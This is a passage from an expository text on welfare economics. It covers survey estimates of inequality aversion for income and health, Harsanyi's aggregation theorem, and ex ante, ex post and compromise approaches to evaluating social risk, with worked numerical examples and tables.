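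As with the Atkinson index, these values of λ apply to income, not utility. If utility is the square root of income, the formula given earlier for combining the two kinds of concavity makes λ for income equal to 1/2 + λ/2, where the λ in the formula is the parameter of W. An estimate of 2.5 for income then implies a λ of 4 for utility, and an estimate of 0.25 implies −0.5, which would mean giving extra weight to the gains of the better-off. Few people who support redistribution would endorse that, so either the value of extra money falls much more slowly than the square root implies, or respondents have something else in mind when they think about the bucket, such as the unfairness of taking money from its owner.

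Hurley and colleagues tried to keep such thoughts out of their survey in Ontario. They described a hypothetical country where respondents would never live and where people differed only in income. The government had to choose between two policies. The survey showed only the incomes that five equally large groups would have under each policy, with no starting point from which anyone could gain or lose. One policy produced Canada's actual distribution. The other had a 10% higher average but was more unequal, by just enough that someone with a particular λ, from 1 to 3, would find the two equally good. Choosing the more equal policy therefore implied a higher λ.

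In a repeat of the experiment using healthy life expectancy, respondents were, on average, more averse to inequality in income than in health. But the average for health describes few of them, because nearly half showed very little aversion and nearly half showed a great deal.

Costa-Font and Cowell (2025) used representative surveys in England for *Specific egalitarianism?* and found average values of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. They asked some questions directly, as trade-offs between the average and its distribution. In others, respondents chose between lotteries representing societies in which an imaginary grandchild would live. The second method makes people impartial by hiding the grandchild's position, but their answers also depend on their attitude to risk, and they found that risk aversion was one of the main influences.

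### Healthy years in the Netherlands

Health services need a number for inequality aversion if they want to weigh a programme's total benefit against its effect on inequality. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) estimated one from a June 2025 survey of Dutch adults.

Respondents chose between two programmes for a society with two groups, one of which could expect 74 healthy years and the other 62. Programme A added seven years for the better-off group and three for the worse-off. Programme B added three years for the better-off group and, in the first question, eight for the worse-off. Later questions lowered the eight years to two, one year at a time. The point at which someone switched from B to A showed how many years in total they would give up to help the worse-off group.

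| Worse-off group's gain in B that makes the programmes equally good | Total gain given up | λ for health | Weight on a small gain to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 years | 1 year | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 5 years | 2 years | 3.86 | 1.98 |
| 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 5.36 | 2.58 |
| 4 years | 3 years | 7.43 | 3.72 |
| 3 years | 4 years | infinite | infinite |

The median respondent switched between five and four years, which gives a λ of 5.36. This person would accept a total gain of 7.5 years instead of 10 to help the worse-off group, and 89% of respondents would give up at least some of the total gain.

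The last two questions also tested the Pareto axiom. When B added three years for both groups, the worse-off group did equally well under A and B, but the better-off group got four fewer years under B, so choosing B violates strong Pareto. When B added only two years for the worse-off group, both groups did better under A, so choosing B also violates weak Pareto. The survey has a category for people who answered this way, and no value of λ can represent their choices.

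Suppose a Dutch health agency can fund either a programme that adds 100 healthy years in the better-off group or one that adds 40 in the worse-off group. At the median weight, the 40 years count as 103, so the agency should choose the smaller programme, with a price of fairness of 60%. If λ were 0.8, the English average for health, the weight would be only 1.15 and the larger programme would be clearly better. The US survey *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* found a much higher median λ of 9.1, with a weight of about 7 on gains to the poorest fifth compared with the richest.

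A λ of 5.36 is less extreme than it sounds next to the figures for income, because healthy life expectancy varies much less than income does. With a λ of 1, a person who earns a fifth as much as another gets five times the weight, whereas a healthy life expectancy of 74 years is only 19% higher than one of 62.

The Dutch estimate depends on which respondents are included. Of the 1,101 people who finished the survey, 472 passed all the checks, which excluded those who misread graphs, misunderstood the questions, rushed or answered inconsistently. People who passed gave fewer extreme answers. Excluding the rest seems right, but the median then describes a minority of the sample, reweighted to match the population by age, sex and education.

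In a second round, the survey described the two groups as the richest and the poorest fifth. About 52% of respondents answered as before, 31% gave up more total health for the worse-off group, and 18% gave up less. For respondents who changed their answers, W violates anonymity if its only inputs are healthy years, since it matters which group has 62 of them.

The median of 5.36 also applies to healthy years, not utility, so it equals the welfare function's λ only if a person's utility is proportional to their healthy years. If utility were the square root of healthy years, the welfare function would need a λ of about 9.7 to produce the same choices, because the two groups' utilities would differ by only 9%.

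## Harsanyi's theorem on risk

When the result of every policy is certain, many welfare functions satisfy both strong Pareto and strict concavity. But most real policies are gambles. A vaccine may not work, for example. A natural way to extend the Pareto axiom to gambles is to apply it to each person's preferences among them. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that this extension, combined with the standard theory of choice under risk, leaves only weighted sums of utilities as possible welfare functions.

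The lotteries in question produce whole utility profiles. A coin toss might lead to A = (10, 1) on heads and C = (4, 4) on tails, which gives person 1 an expected utility of 7 and person 2 an expected utility of 2.5. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by their own expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility. Each outcome has a number W, and one lottery is socially better than another exactly when its probability-weighted average of W is higher.
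3. The Pareto axiom holds for lotteries. If one lottery gives everyone at least as much expected utility as another, it is at least as good. If it also gives someone more, it is better.

The conclusion is that, for some positive weights a1, ..., an and some constant b,

W = a1u1 + ... + anun + b

The constant has no effect on any ranking. Economists call premise 3 ex ante Pareto because it applies to people's prospects before the risk resolves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Harsanyi originally assumed only the indifference version, under which two lotteries are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the theorem the same way. With that version, W is still a weighted sum, but the weights can be zero or negative, which allows functions like u1 − u2.

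Under premise 2, two functions that rank all sure outcomes identically, such as the product of utilities and the sum of their logarithms, can disagree about lotteries. Suppose the choice is between (2.2, 2.2) for sure and a coin toss between (1, 1) and (4, 4). The product has a higher average in the coin toss (8.5 against 4.84), but the sum of logarithms is higher in the sure outcome (1.58 against 1.39). We can therefore no longer replace a function with a more convenient one just because both rank sure outcomes the same way.

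### A short proof

Take two profiles u and v, and suppose that the profile midway between them is also a possible outcome.

1. A coin toss between u and v gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities in u and v.
2. The midway profile gives each person the same utility for certain, so everyone is indifferent between it and the coin toss.
3. By premise 3, the two are equally good.
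4. By premise 2, the value of the coin toss is the average of W(u) and W(v).
5. So W at the midway profile equals the average of W(u) and W(v).

Strict concavity requires W to be higher than this average at the midway profile, which contradicts the premises. Repeating the argument with other probabilities shows that W is linear between any two profiles, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. W is still concave in the ordinary sense, but with no discount on further gains.

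The proof assumes that the set of possible outcomes includes every mixture of two possible profiles. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) goes further and assumes that every utility profile is available. The conflict with strict concavity depends on some assumption like this. Suppose the only outcomes are A = (10, 1), B = (5, 4) and C = (4, 4). The sum of square roots has the same values at these outcomes as 0.236u1 + 0.418u2 + 1.384, so anyone who ranks lotteries over A, B and C by the expected sum of square roots satisfies all three premises. Adding a fourth outcome, (4.9, 4.9), breaks this match, because the linear expression equals 4.59 there and the sum of square roots equals 4.43.

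The theorem itself doesn't need the midway profiles. According to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, and later authors supplied several replacements. Their version uses no outside theorems and works for any finite list of outcomes. Here is the idea, for the outcomes (9, 1), (1, 9), (4, 4) and (6, 6):

1. A coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person an expected utility of 5, and so does a coin toss between (4, 4) and (6, 6).
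2. The two tosses are therefore equally good, so W(6, 6) must equal W(9, 1) + W(1, 9) − W(4, 4).
3. Choose any values of W for the first three outcomes, say 10, 10 and 8. Two weights and a constant are enough to match any three such values, and here the plain sum matches them.
4. Step 2 then requires W(6, 6) to be 12, which is also the plain sum at (6, 6).

With more outcomes, Peitler and Schlag drop every outcome whose value the others determine in this way. They match a weighted sum to the remaining outcomes, and that sum then automatically fits the dropped ones.

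### When society overrules everyone

Suppose two people face these options:

- R: a coin toss that leads to (9, 1) or (1, 9)
- S: (4.9, 4.9) for sure

R gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both people prefer it to S. But the sum of square roots is 4 at both (9, 1) and (1, 9), so its expected value is 4 under R, compared with 4.43 under S. A planner who maximises the expected sum of square roots therefore chooses S although both people prefer R, which violates even weak Pareto for lotteries.

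Making S slightly worse doesn't remove the conflict. The square-root planner would choose any equal profile above (4, 4) over R, because 4 is the equally distributed equivalent of (9, 1). The table gives this equivalent for other functions.

| Welfare function | Equally distributed equivalent of (9, 1) | Choice between R and S |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | R |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | 4 | S |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 3.67 | S |
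| Geometric mean | 3 | S |
| Minimum | 1 | S |

In each of the last four rows, the planner overrules both people whenever the sure utility is between the level in the table and 5. A planner who maximises the expected minimum would choose (1.1, 1.1) over R. The table assumes that the planner averages the power means themselves, but averaging the sum of square roots or the sum of logarithms gives the same choices here, because both possible results of R have the same welfare.

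The case for R is that both people know the odds, nobody else is affected, and each of them would pay something to have R instead of S. But everyone also knows that R will leave one person at 1. Anyone who favours S has to reject a premise of the theorem. Some philosophers reject premise 3, and the economist Peter Diamond famously objected to premise 2.

The theorem affects egalitarians and prioritarians for different reasons, as an argument by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk clearly shows. Their argument uses fruit, but it also works with utilities. Here W(0, 0) = 0.

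**Adding up people separately.** A coin toss between (9, 4) and (0, 0) gives person 1 an even chance of 9 or 0 and person 2 an even chance of 4 or 0. So does a coin toss between (9, 0) and (0, 4). By premise 3, the two tosses are equally good, so with W(0, 0) = 0, W(9, 4) = W(9, 0) + W(0, 4). The sum of square roots satisfies this equation, since 5 = 3 + 2. The sum of utilities minus a quarter of the gap between them does not, since it is 11.75 at (9, 4), while its values at (9, 0) and (0, 4) add up to 6.75 + 3 = 9.75.

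**Counting each person's utility in proportion.** Person 1 is indifferent between 4.5 for sure and an even chance of 9 or 0. If person 2 is at 0 either way, premise 3 requires W(4.5, 0) to be half of W(9, 0). The sum of square roots fails this requirement because it is about 2.12 at (4.5, 0) and 3 at (9, 0).

So an egalitarian who penalises gaps violates premise 3 even when two lotteries give each person the same chances, as Broome's alternatives G and H do. A prioritarian instead disputes premise 3 over how much a risk matters to the person who bears it.

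### Where the weights come from

The three premises don't determine the weights or require society to treat people alike. For example, the function 1000u1 + u2 satisfies all three. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then equally good. Together with premise 3, anonymity also rules out any preference for equality at a given total. For example, everyone is indifferent between R and (5, 5) for sure, so by premise 3 the two are equally good. By anonymity, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, so R is as good as either of them. Therefore (9, 1) is as good as (5, 5).

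Equal weights mean something only if people's utilities have a common unit. If we multiply person 2's utilities by ten and divide person 2's weight by ten, every social ranking stays the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always make W a plain sum by multiplying each person's utilities by their weight. So a proof that W is "the sum of utilities" doesn't by itself show that everyone's interests count equally.

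Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, show how this affects policy analysis. Suppose there are two equally large groups and two policies, a and b, and b gives everyone utility 0. In group 1, policy a gives utility 1 to 90% of people and −1 to the rest. In group 2, it gives utility 1 to 30% and −1 to 70%. The group averages are 0.8 and −0.4, so the sum favours a. If everyone in group 2 cares three times as much, that group's average becomes −1.2 and the sum favours b. Nobody would choose differently in the two cases, even among lotteries, so choice data can't distinguish them, and the analyst has to decide which one applies.

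One possible solution is to scale each person's utility so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then add the utilities. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule by adding anonymity and other axioms to Harsanyi's premises. One takes the best and worst options from the feasible set, and the other takes them from all the outcomes that society considers possible.

The choice of which outcomes to count can reverse the ranking. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce, a planner has two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we count only x and y, each child's utility runs from 0 to 1 between them, so x scores 4 and y scores 1. If we also count outcomes in which one of the other children dies, one toy becomes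 a tiny fraction of each child's utility range, and y wins easily. Peitler and Schlag recommend the feasible set for bargaining and the wider set for public policy. The wider set gives the right answer here, but whoever decides which outcomes belong in it has a large influence on the result.

In 1953 Harsanyi published another argument for equal weights. An impartial observer imagines having the same chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If the observer maximises expected utility, the outcome (9, 1) is worth (1/2) × 9 + (1/2) × 1 = 5, which is the average. This explains why the weights should be equal, but it assumes the observer can already put both people's utilities on one scale.

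### Sure outcomes and the meaning of utility

The theorem doesn't restrict someone who ranks only sure outcomes. But a planner can't avoid the problem by using square roots for sure outcomes and the plain sum for risky ones. A sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1, so premise 2 requires the same W for both.

The utilities in the theorem also come from people's choices among lotteries, so they need not measure well-being. Suppose instead that the numbers in R and S do measure well-being, and that each person chooses among lotteries to maximize the expected square root of their well-being. R then gives each person an expected utility of 2, and S gives 2.21. Both people prefer S, and so does the planner who adds square roots of well-being. The conflict arises only if the planner is more cautious on people's behalf than they are for themselves.

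Fleurbaey and Mongin report that this gap between utility and well-being led Amartya Sen to call the result "primarily a representation theorem". Sen's point is correct, but it helps supporters of concavity less than it may seem to, because under Harsanyi's premises and anonymity, W can be strictly concave in well-being only to the extent that people are averse to risks to their own well-being. Anyone who wants W to be more concave than that faces the conflict between R and S again.

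### If the Pareto axiom only nearly holds

Real planners might follow premise 3 most of the time but make small exceptions. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies how far such exceptions can move W from a weighted sum. Suppose that whenever everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the first lottery's expected W is at most ε below the second's. Nascimento proves that this condition holds exactly when some weighted sum with nonnegative weights is always within ε/2 of W.

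Let utilities range from 0 to 10, and let W be the sum of square roots for two people, which ranges from 0 to 6.32. The worst violation involves these two options:

- (2.5, 2.5) for sure
- (10, 10) with probability 1/4 and (0, 0) with probability 3/4

Both people are indifferent, but the expected sum of square roots is 3.16 for the sure outcome and 1.58 for the gamble. So ε is 1.58, a quarter of W's whole range, and every weighted sum differs from W by at least 0.79 for some outcome. The two people are always equally well off in this example, so inequality doesn't explain the planner's preference for the sure outcome.

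When the stakes are lower, the sum of square roots is much closer to a weighted sum. If utilities range only from 4 to 5, ε is about 0.0066, or 1.4% of W's range. A planner who uses square roots will therefore rarely overrule people by much on small policies, but the violations can be large for policies that could ruin or transform someone's life.

Even with an approximate version of strong Pareto, the nearby weighted sum in Nascimento's bound may have to give somebody a weight of zero. Nascimento needs a stronger condition to exclude this.

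### Undecided people and different beliefs

Premise 1 assumes that people can always compare two lotteries. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person may find several utility functions plausible and considers one lottery at least as good as another only if it has at least as much expected utility under all of them. Society may be undecided in the same way. For cases in which some people can't decide, they add the axiom that if nobody considers x at least as good as y, society must not either.

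They prove that this axiom holds exactly when, whichever plausible utility function is picked for each person, some weighted sum of those functions is a plausible utility function for society. The result requires two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their utility functions. Indecision makes the social ranking less complete, but these social utility functions are still weighted sums, so they don't discount further gains in a person's utility.

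Premise 3 and expected utility for society are compatible if everyone accepts the same probabilities, but Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that they generally conflict when people form their own. Suppose person 1 thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%, and person 2 thinks it is 10%. They can have (5, 5) for sure, or make a bet that leads to (6, 0) if it rains and (0, 6) if it doesn't. Each expects 5.4 from the bet, so both prefer it.

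The bet reduces the total from 10 to 6 whether or not it rains, so here even the plain sum violates the Pareto axiom. But the case for following people's unanimous preference is weaker than it was for R, where both people agreed on the odds. These two want to bet only because they disagree about the chance of rain, and at least one of them must be wrong.

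## Ways to keep inequality aversion under risk

Anyone who wants W to be strictly concave in the utilities that people maximise has to reject a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Economists who reject expected utility for society usually take an ex ante approach, which judges people's prospects before the outcome is known. Those who reject the Pareto axiom for lotteries take an ex post approach, which judges the resulting distribution. Others accept every premise and question what the utilities measure.

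In the example from the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, R is a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), and S is (4.9, 4.9) for sure. Both people prefer R.

### Judging people's prospects

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the premise that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to person 1 outright or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

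Suppose the person who gets the good ends up at 9 and the other at 1. Giving it to person 1 yields (9, 1) for certain, while option R tosses the coin to decide who gets it. If (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, both results of the toss have the same W, so R is as good as (9, 1) for certain. Diamond thought R was better because it gives person 2 a chance of getting the good.

A court took this view in the case of Holmes, a sailor who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. As Epstein and Segal recount, the judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because people with equal rights deserve an equal footing and partly because lots prevent favouritism. Only the first reason supports the view that a toss is better in itself, because a government that was certain to be unbiased would not need a safeguard against favouritism.

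An ex ante planner can justify the toss by applying a concave W to people's expected utilities. R gives each person an expected utility of 5, so the sum of square roots is 4.47, compared with 4 for (9, 1) and 4.43 for S. This planner therefore ranks R above S, as both people do, and satisfies the Pareto axiom for lotteries in general.

Epstein and Segal derive a family of such functions. They keep strong Pareto for lotteries and continuity, and replace expected utility for society with two weaker conditions:

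- If two lotteries are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse.
- If two lotteries are equally good for society, but someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

They prove that W must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. For two people with positive expected utilities, the product of those utilities is an example. It equals the squared mean minus the variance and, unlike the plain mean minus the variance, never falls when someone gains. The sum of square roots satisfies the second condition but not the first. It ranks (9, 1) and (4, 4) as equally good, but a quarter chance of (9, 1) and a three-quarters chance of (4, 4) scores 4.09, while swapping those chances gives 4.11.

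The main objection to the ex ante approach is that it violates statewise dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it gives a better outcome in every possible state. The planner above prefers R to S, but the same sum of square roots ranks both (9, 1) and (1, 9) below (4.9, 4.9), so the planner knows that R will give a worse outcome however the coin lands. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives an example. Suppose climate change will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the opposite, and that either result would be much worse than no climate change. If everyone has a good enough chance of being on the winning side, an ex ante planner will consider climate change harmless.

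One could reply that (9, 1) is a better outcome after a fair toss than by decree, because person 2 has had a chance. Fleurbaey accepts that a person's utility may include the value of having had a chance, a view Broome defends. This explains why R could be better than (9, 1), but it gives little reason to prefer R to S. With the sum of square roots, the chance would have to raise the loser's utility from 1 to about 2.04 for the result of the toss to be as good as (4.9, 4.9).

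### Tossing the coin again

Diamond's preference also seems to lead to endless tossing. Suppose the coin lands heads and person 1 is about to receive the good. The planner now faces (9, 1) for certain, which scores 4, while another toss would score 4.47, so the planner tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so the good never reaches anyone.

Epstein and Segal reply that this planner has forgotten the first toss. Person 2 has already had an equal chance, so the two people no longer have equal claims. They propose that the planner judge every remaining option together with the result that didn't happen, using the original probabilities:

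- Keeping the result combines the lost (1, 9) with (9, 1). The expected utilities are (5, 5), which score 4.47.
- Tossing again combines the lost (1, 9) with another toss worth (5, 5). The expected utilities are (3, 7), which score 4.38.

The planner therefore keeps the result.

In Epstein and Segal's example, a government has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. W is the product of the utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives both an expected utility of 7. But once person 1 has won the health, the product is 12 × 2 = 24 if they share the money and 10 × 3 = 30 if person 2 gets all of it, so a planner who ignores the toss and maximizes the product again will break the plan. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, W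 becomes u1u2 + 12u1 + 2u2, which is 172 for sharing the money and 156 for giving it all to person 2, so the planner keeps to the plan.

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, similarly argues that ignoring the past may be rational for an individual but is unappealing for a society. He requires later judgements to respect earlier ones.

The reply stops the endless tossing, but it makes the planner indifferent to the loser's fate, which many egalitarians would dislike. Suppose that after the coin lands heads, the planner unexpectedly gets a chance to move three units from person 1 to person 2 without loss, which would give (6, 4). Averaged with the (1, 9) that tails would have given, this yields expected utilities of (3.5, 6.5), which score 4.42, so the planner leaves person 2 at 1.

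Which lotteries count also matters. Harsanyi asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the biological lottery of birth. Epstein and Segal answer that their theorem doesn't determine when the history begins or what weights people start with. This reply defends the theorem, but a planner still has to decide whether someone born with a serious illness has already had a fair chance.

One can also drop the assumption that society has preferences among lotteries. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey instead apply utilitarianism to society's choices, and derive welfare measures based on quantiles of the gains and losses. In the earlier example, their policy a benefits 60% of people and harms 40%. A planner who looks at the median effect approves it, and one who looks at the 25th percentile, counting up from the biggest loser, rejects it. Putting some people's utilities on a larger scale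 changes neither verdict.

### Judging the distribution that results

An ex post planner applies expected utility to social welfare, ranking lotteries by the expected value of a concave W. As shown earlier, when W is the sum of square roots, this planner chooses S even though both people prefer R. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico defended this approach in 2006. The usual argument for it is that each person's expected utility leaves out the inequality that R is certain to produce.

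Fleurbaey also argues that the planner is better informed than the two people. Before the toss in R, the planner already knows that one person will end up at 9 and the other at 1, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know who gets which. Each person cares which utility will be theirs but doesn't know it yet. If they found out, one would prefer R and the other would prefer S. Their agreement therefore depends on ignorance, and economists usually give informed preferences priority over uninformed ones.

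This is convincing if the toss stands for a hidden fact, such as which of two people carries a disease, but less so if nothing yet determines who will lose, because the planner is then not protecting anyone's informed preference. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks come from ignorance of the facts, and that even in an undetermined world, people know more about the result after the risk resolves than before.

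In a third option, T, a coin toss gives both people 9 or both people 1. Each expects 5, so both prefer T to S. T can't lead to inequality, and the planner knows no more about the result than they do. But the expected sum of square roots is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 for T, the same as for R, so the ex post planner still chooses S. Fleurbaey considers this choice hard to justify, because concern about inequality can't explain it.

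A prioritarian can explain it, because on the Priority View the risk of leaving two people at 1 counts heavily against T even though nobody would be better off than they are. This position is consistent, but it makes the planner more cautious about each person's life than that person is, even though nobody else's interests are at stake.

### Fleurbaey's compromise

Fleurbaey looks for a criterion that overrules people in R but not in T. He begins with three axioms:

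1. **Dominance:** if one prospect gives an outcome at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good.
2. **Pareto for equal risk:** suppose that two prospects always leave everyone equally well off. If everyone has a higher expected utility in the first, it is better.
3. **Pareto without risk:** if everyone is better off in one sure outcome than in another, it is better.

With continuity, these axioms imply that society must rank prospects by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be as good as the actual profile if everyone had it. The proof replaces each outcome with an equal one. For the sum of square roots, it goes as follows:

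1. Both (9, 1) and (1, 9) are as good as (4, 4). By dominance, R is as good as (4, 4) for sure.
2. T already leaves people equal, so it needs no replacement. Each person has an expected utility of 5, as in (5, 5) for sure. By Pareto for equal risk and continuity, T is as good as (5, 5).
3. S is (4.9, 4.9). So T is better than S, and S is better than R.

The table compares the four criteria. Only the order within each row matters, since the rows use different scales.

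| Criterion | (9, 1) for sure | R | S | T | Ranking of R, S and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of expected utilities | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 | R and T tied, then S |
| Ex ante: sum of square roots of expected utilities | 4 | 4.47 | 4.43 | 4.47 | R and T tied, then S |
| Ex post: expected sum of square roots | 4 | 4 | 4.43 | 4 | S, then R and T tied |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 4 | 4 | 4.9 | 5 | T, then S, then R |

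The axioms don't require society to follow expected utility theory. The averaging comes from the expected utilities in the second axiom. The third and fourth criteria also rank all sure outcomes the same way and differ only in how much an improvement counts. Pareto for equal risk requires the value of (5, 5) to be halfway between those of (9, 9) and (1, 1), so W can't be strictly concave. It can still be concave and rank equal distributions strictly above unequal ones with the same total, as the power mean with p = 1/2 does.

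The compromise's ranking also depends on how people's risks are correlated. Let 9 be the utility of a long life and 1 that of an early death. In R exactly one person dies early, and in T both do or neither does. If each person's fate depends on a separate coin, the equally distributed equivalent is 9, 4, 4 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 4.5. The expected number of early deaths is one in all three cases, but the compromise values T at 5, the separate coins at 4.5 and R at 4. The ex ante and ex post criteria in the table each give all three the same value.

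Many people would instead consider the risk that everyone dies to be the worst. Fleurbaey thinks this reaction comes from the worry that a catastrophe would endanger later generations, whom his model already includes in the population. If we set that worry aside, his ranking seems right to me only for someone who cares about inequality among the victims and survivors but doesn't also value the survival of the group.

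The choice of function affects how often the planner overrules people. Suppose person 1 has 9 for sure, while person 2 can have 1.9 for sure or an even chance of 4 or 0. Person 2 prefers the gamble, but the power mean with p = 1/2 ranks the sure option higher (4.79 against 4.25). The Gini function with weights 2/3 and 1/3 ranks the gamble higher (4.33 against 4.27), because person 2 is worse off in every outcome and so always gets the same weight. Fleurbaey proves that if society must respect expected utilities whenever the people in each prospect keep the same ranks in every state, then dominance, anonymity and continuity leave only generalised Gini functions. These can still be very averse to inequality. Without continuity, a version of leximin is also possible, which compares the expected utility of the worst-off position first, then that of the second-worst-off, and so on.

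### The loss of separate evaluation

A serious drawback of the compromise is that a planner can't evaluate a risk without knowing how well off the people it doesn't affect are. Suppose person 1 can have a utility of 4.5 for sure or a coin toss between 9 and 1, and person 2's utility is the same either way. The table shows the expected equally distributed equivalent, again with square roots.

| Person 2's utility | Coin toss for person 1 | 4.5 for person 1 |
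|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| 9 | 6.50 | 6.56 |

The planner prefers the coin toss if person 2 is badly off and the sure option if person 2 is well off. Under the ex ante and ex post sums of square roots, this choice does not depend on how well off person 2 is.

As Fleurbaey points out, the only people who face no risk are the dead. If we count them, we may need to know how well off our ancestors were before we can decide about future climate risks. If we leave them out, the evaluation depends on when we make it, because people alive today will eventually die.

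Could we simply require the planner to respect a subgroup's preferences whenever its members share the same risk and everyone else faces none? Fleurbaey shows that this rules out inequality aversion. Here is his argument with different numbers, using the sum of square roots for sure outcomes:

1. In prospect X, a coin toss gives person 1 either 9.1 or 1.1, and person 2 gets 5 either way. Person 1 expects 5.1, so X is better than (5, 5) for sure.
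2. In prospect Y, a coin toss gives both people 7 or both people 2.9. Each expects 4.95, so (5, 5) is better than Y. Therefore X is better than Y.
3. But (7, 7) is better than (9.1, 5), whose equally distributed equivalent is 6.90, and (2.9, 2.9) is better than (1.1, 5), whose equivalent is 2.70. By dominance, Y is at least as good as X, which is a contradiction.

In general, dominance and this subgroup axiom allow only weighted sums of expected utilities. This result is stronger than Harsanyi's in that it doesn't assume social preferences follow expected utility theory and applies the Pareto axiom to far fewer lotteries.

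Fleurbaey replies that inequality between generations may matter. With a Gini function, future people may take any risk that keeps them better off than their ancestors in every state. The planner hesitates only when bad luck could leave them worse off, much as defenders of sustainability do. Fleurbaey also argues that leaving out the dead would rarely cause inconsistent plans in practice, since few decisions affect only future generations.

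The sustainability reply makes the dependence on the past look less strange, but it doesn't remove the practical problem that health agencies face without separability.

### Mixing the approaches

Some economists average an ex ante and an ex post criterion. For R, the equally distributed equivalent of people's expected utilities (ex ante) is 5, and the expected equally distributed equivalent (ex post) is 4. An equal-weight average gives R 4.5 and (9, 1) for sure only 4, so it satisfies Diamond. It also ranks T above S.

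But the mixture has the problems of both approaches. It ranks R above (4.2, 4.2) for sure, although both possible results of R are worse. It also ranks S above R, although both people prefer R. Fleurbaey rejects such mixtures for this reason, and Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, add that they typically make it impossible to evaluate either people or states separately.

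Fleurbaey and colleagues study a more careful kind of mixing, in which a person's situation after the toss includes what could have happened to them. In one of their examples, each person's utility is a blend of what they get and what they expected. With equal weights, the loser in R counts as having 3, halfway between 1 and 5, and the winner as having 7. One version of their criterion then takes the expected geometric mean of the blended utilities:

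| Prospect | Blended utilities | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) for sure | (9, 1) | 3 |
| R | (7, 3) or (3, 7) | 4.58 |
| S | (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 |
| T | (7, 7) or (3, 3) | 5 |

This criterion ranks the fair toss above giving the good to person 1 outright, and respects people's preferences between S and T. It satisfies dominance if (9, 1) after a fair toss counts as a different outcome from (9, 1) without one.

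This approach only partly solves the subgroup problem. A bystander's level of utility no longer matters, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, but the bystander's presence can still change the decision. Suppose the options are 4.9 for sure and a toss for 9 or 1. If only person 1 faces this choice, the planner chooses the sure option, whatever the other person has. If both people face the same toss, the planner lets them take it. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that, under their other axioms, a criterion that ignores the bystander completely can respect people's expected utilities when everyone faces the same risk or give priority to the worst-off after the risk resolves, but not both.

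### Dominance arguments for a sum

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, argue against the compromise using statewise dominance for society and a weak Pareto axiom that doesn't assume expected utility for anyone. One prospect stochastically dominates another for a person if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level of utility, and a higher chance for some level. The axiom requires society to prefer a prospect that stochastically dominates another for someone and is at least as good in this sense for everyone else. It also requires society to treat two prospects as equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of utility in both.

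These axioms rule out functions that aren't separable. Recall the choice between (10, 1) and (5, 4) with a third person, where the egalitarian function favours (5, 4) if the third person is at 0 and (10, 1) if the third person is at 12. Consider two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | (10, 1, 0) | (5, 4, 12) |
| Second toss | (5, 4, 0) | (10, 1, 12) |

The egalitarian function ranks the second toss higher whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by statewise dominance the second toss is better. But each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the two tosses must be equally good.

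Given continuity and a condition that a large enough change for one person can offset changes for the others, Gustafsson and colleagues prove that society must maximise the expected sum of some increasing functions of people's utilities. The proof moves all the value into a single state. For example, if the functions are square roots and there are two people, a coin toss between (9, 4) on heads and (1, 4) on tails is as good as one between (25, 0) and (0, 9), since the sums are 5 and 3 in both. Moving the 9 from tails to heads gives (25, 9) or (0, 0) and leaves Person 2's chances unchanged. This toss is as good as one between (64, 0) and (0, 0), and any two tosses of this form are easy to compare.

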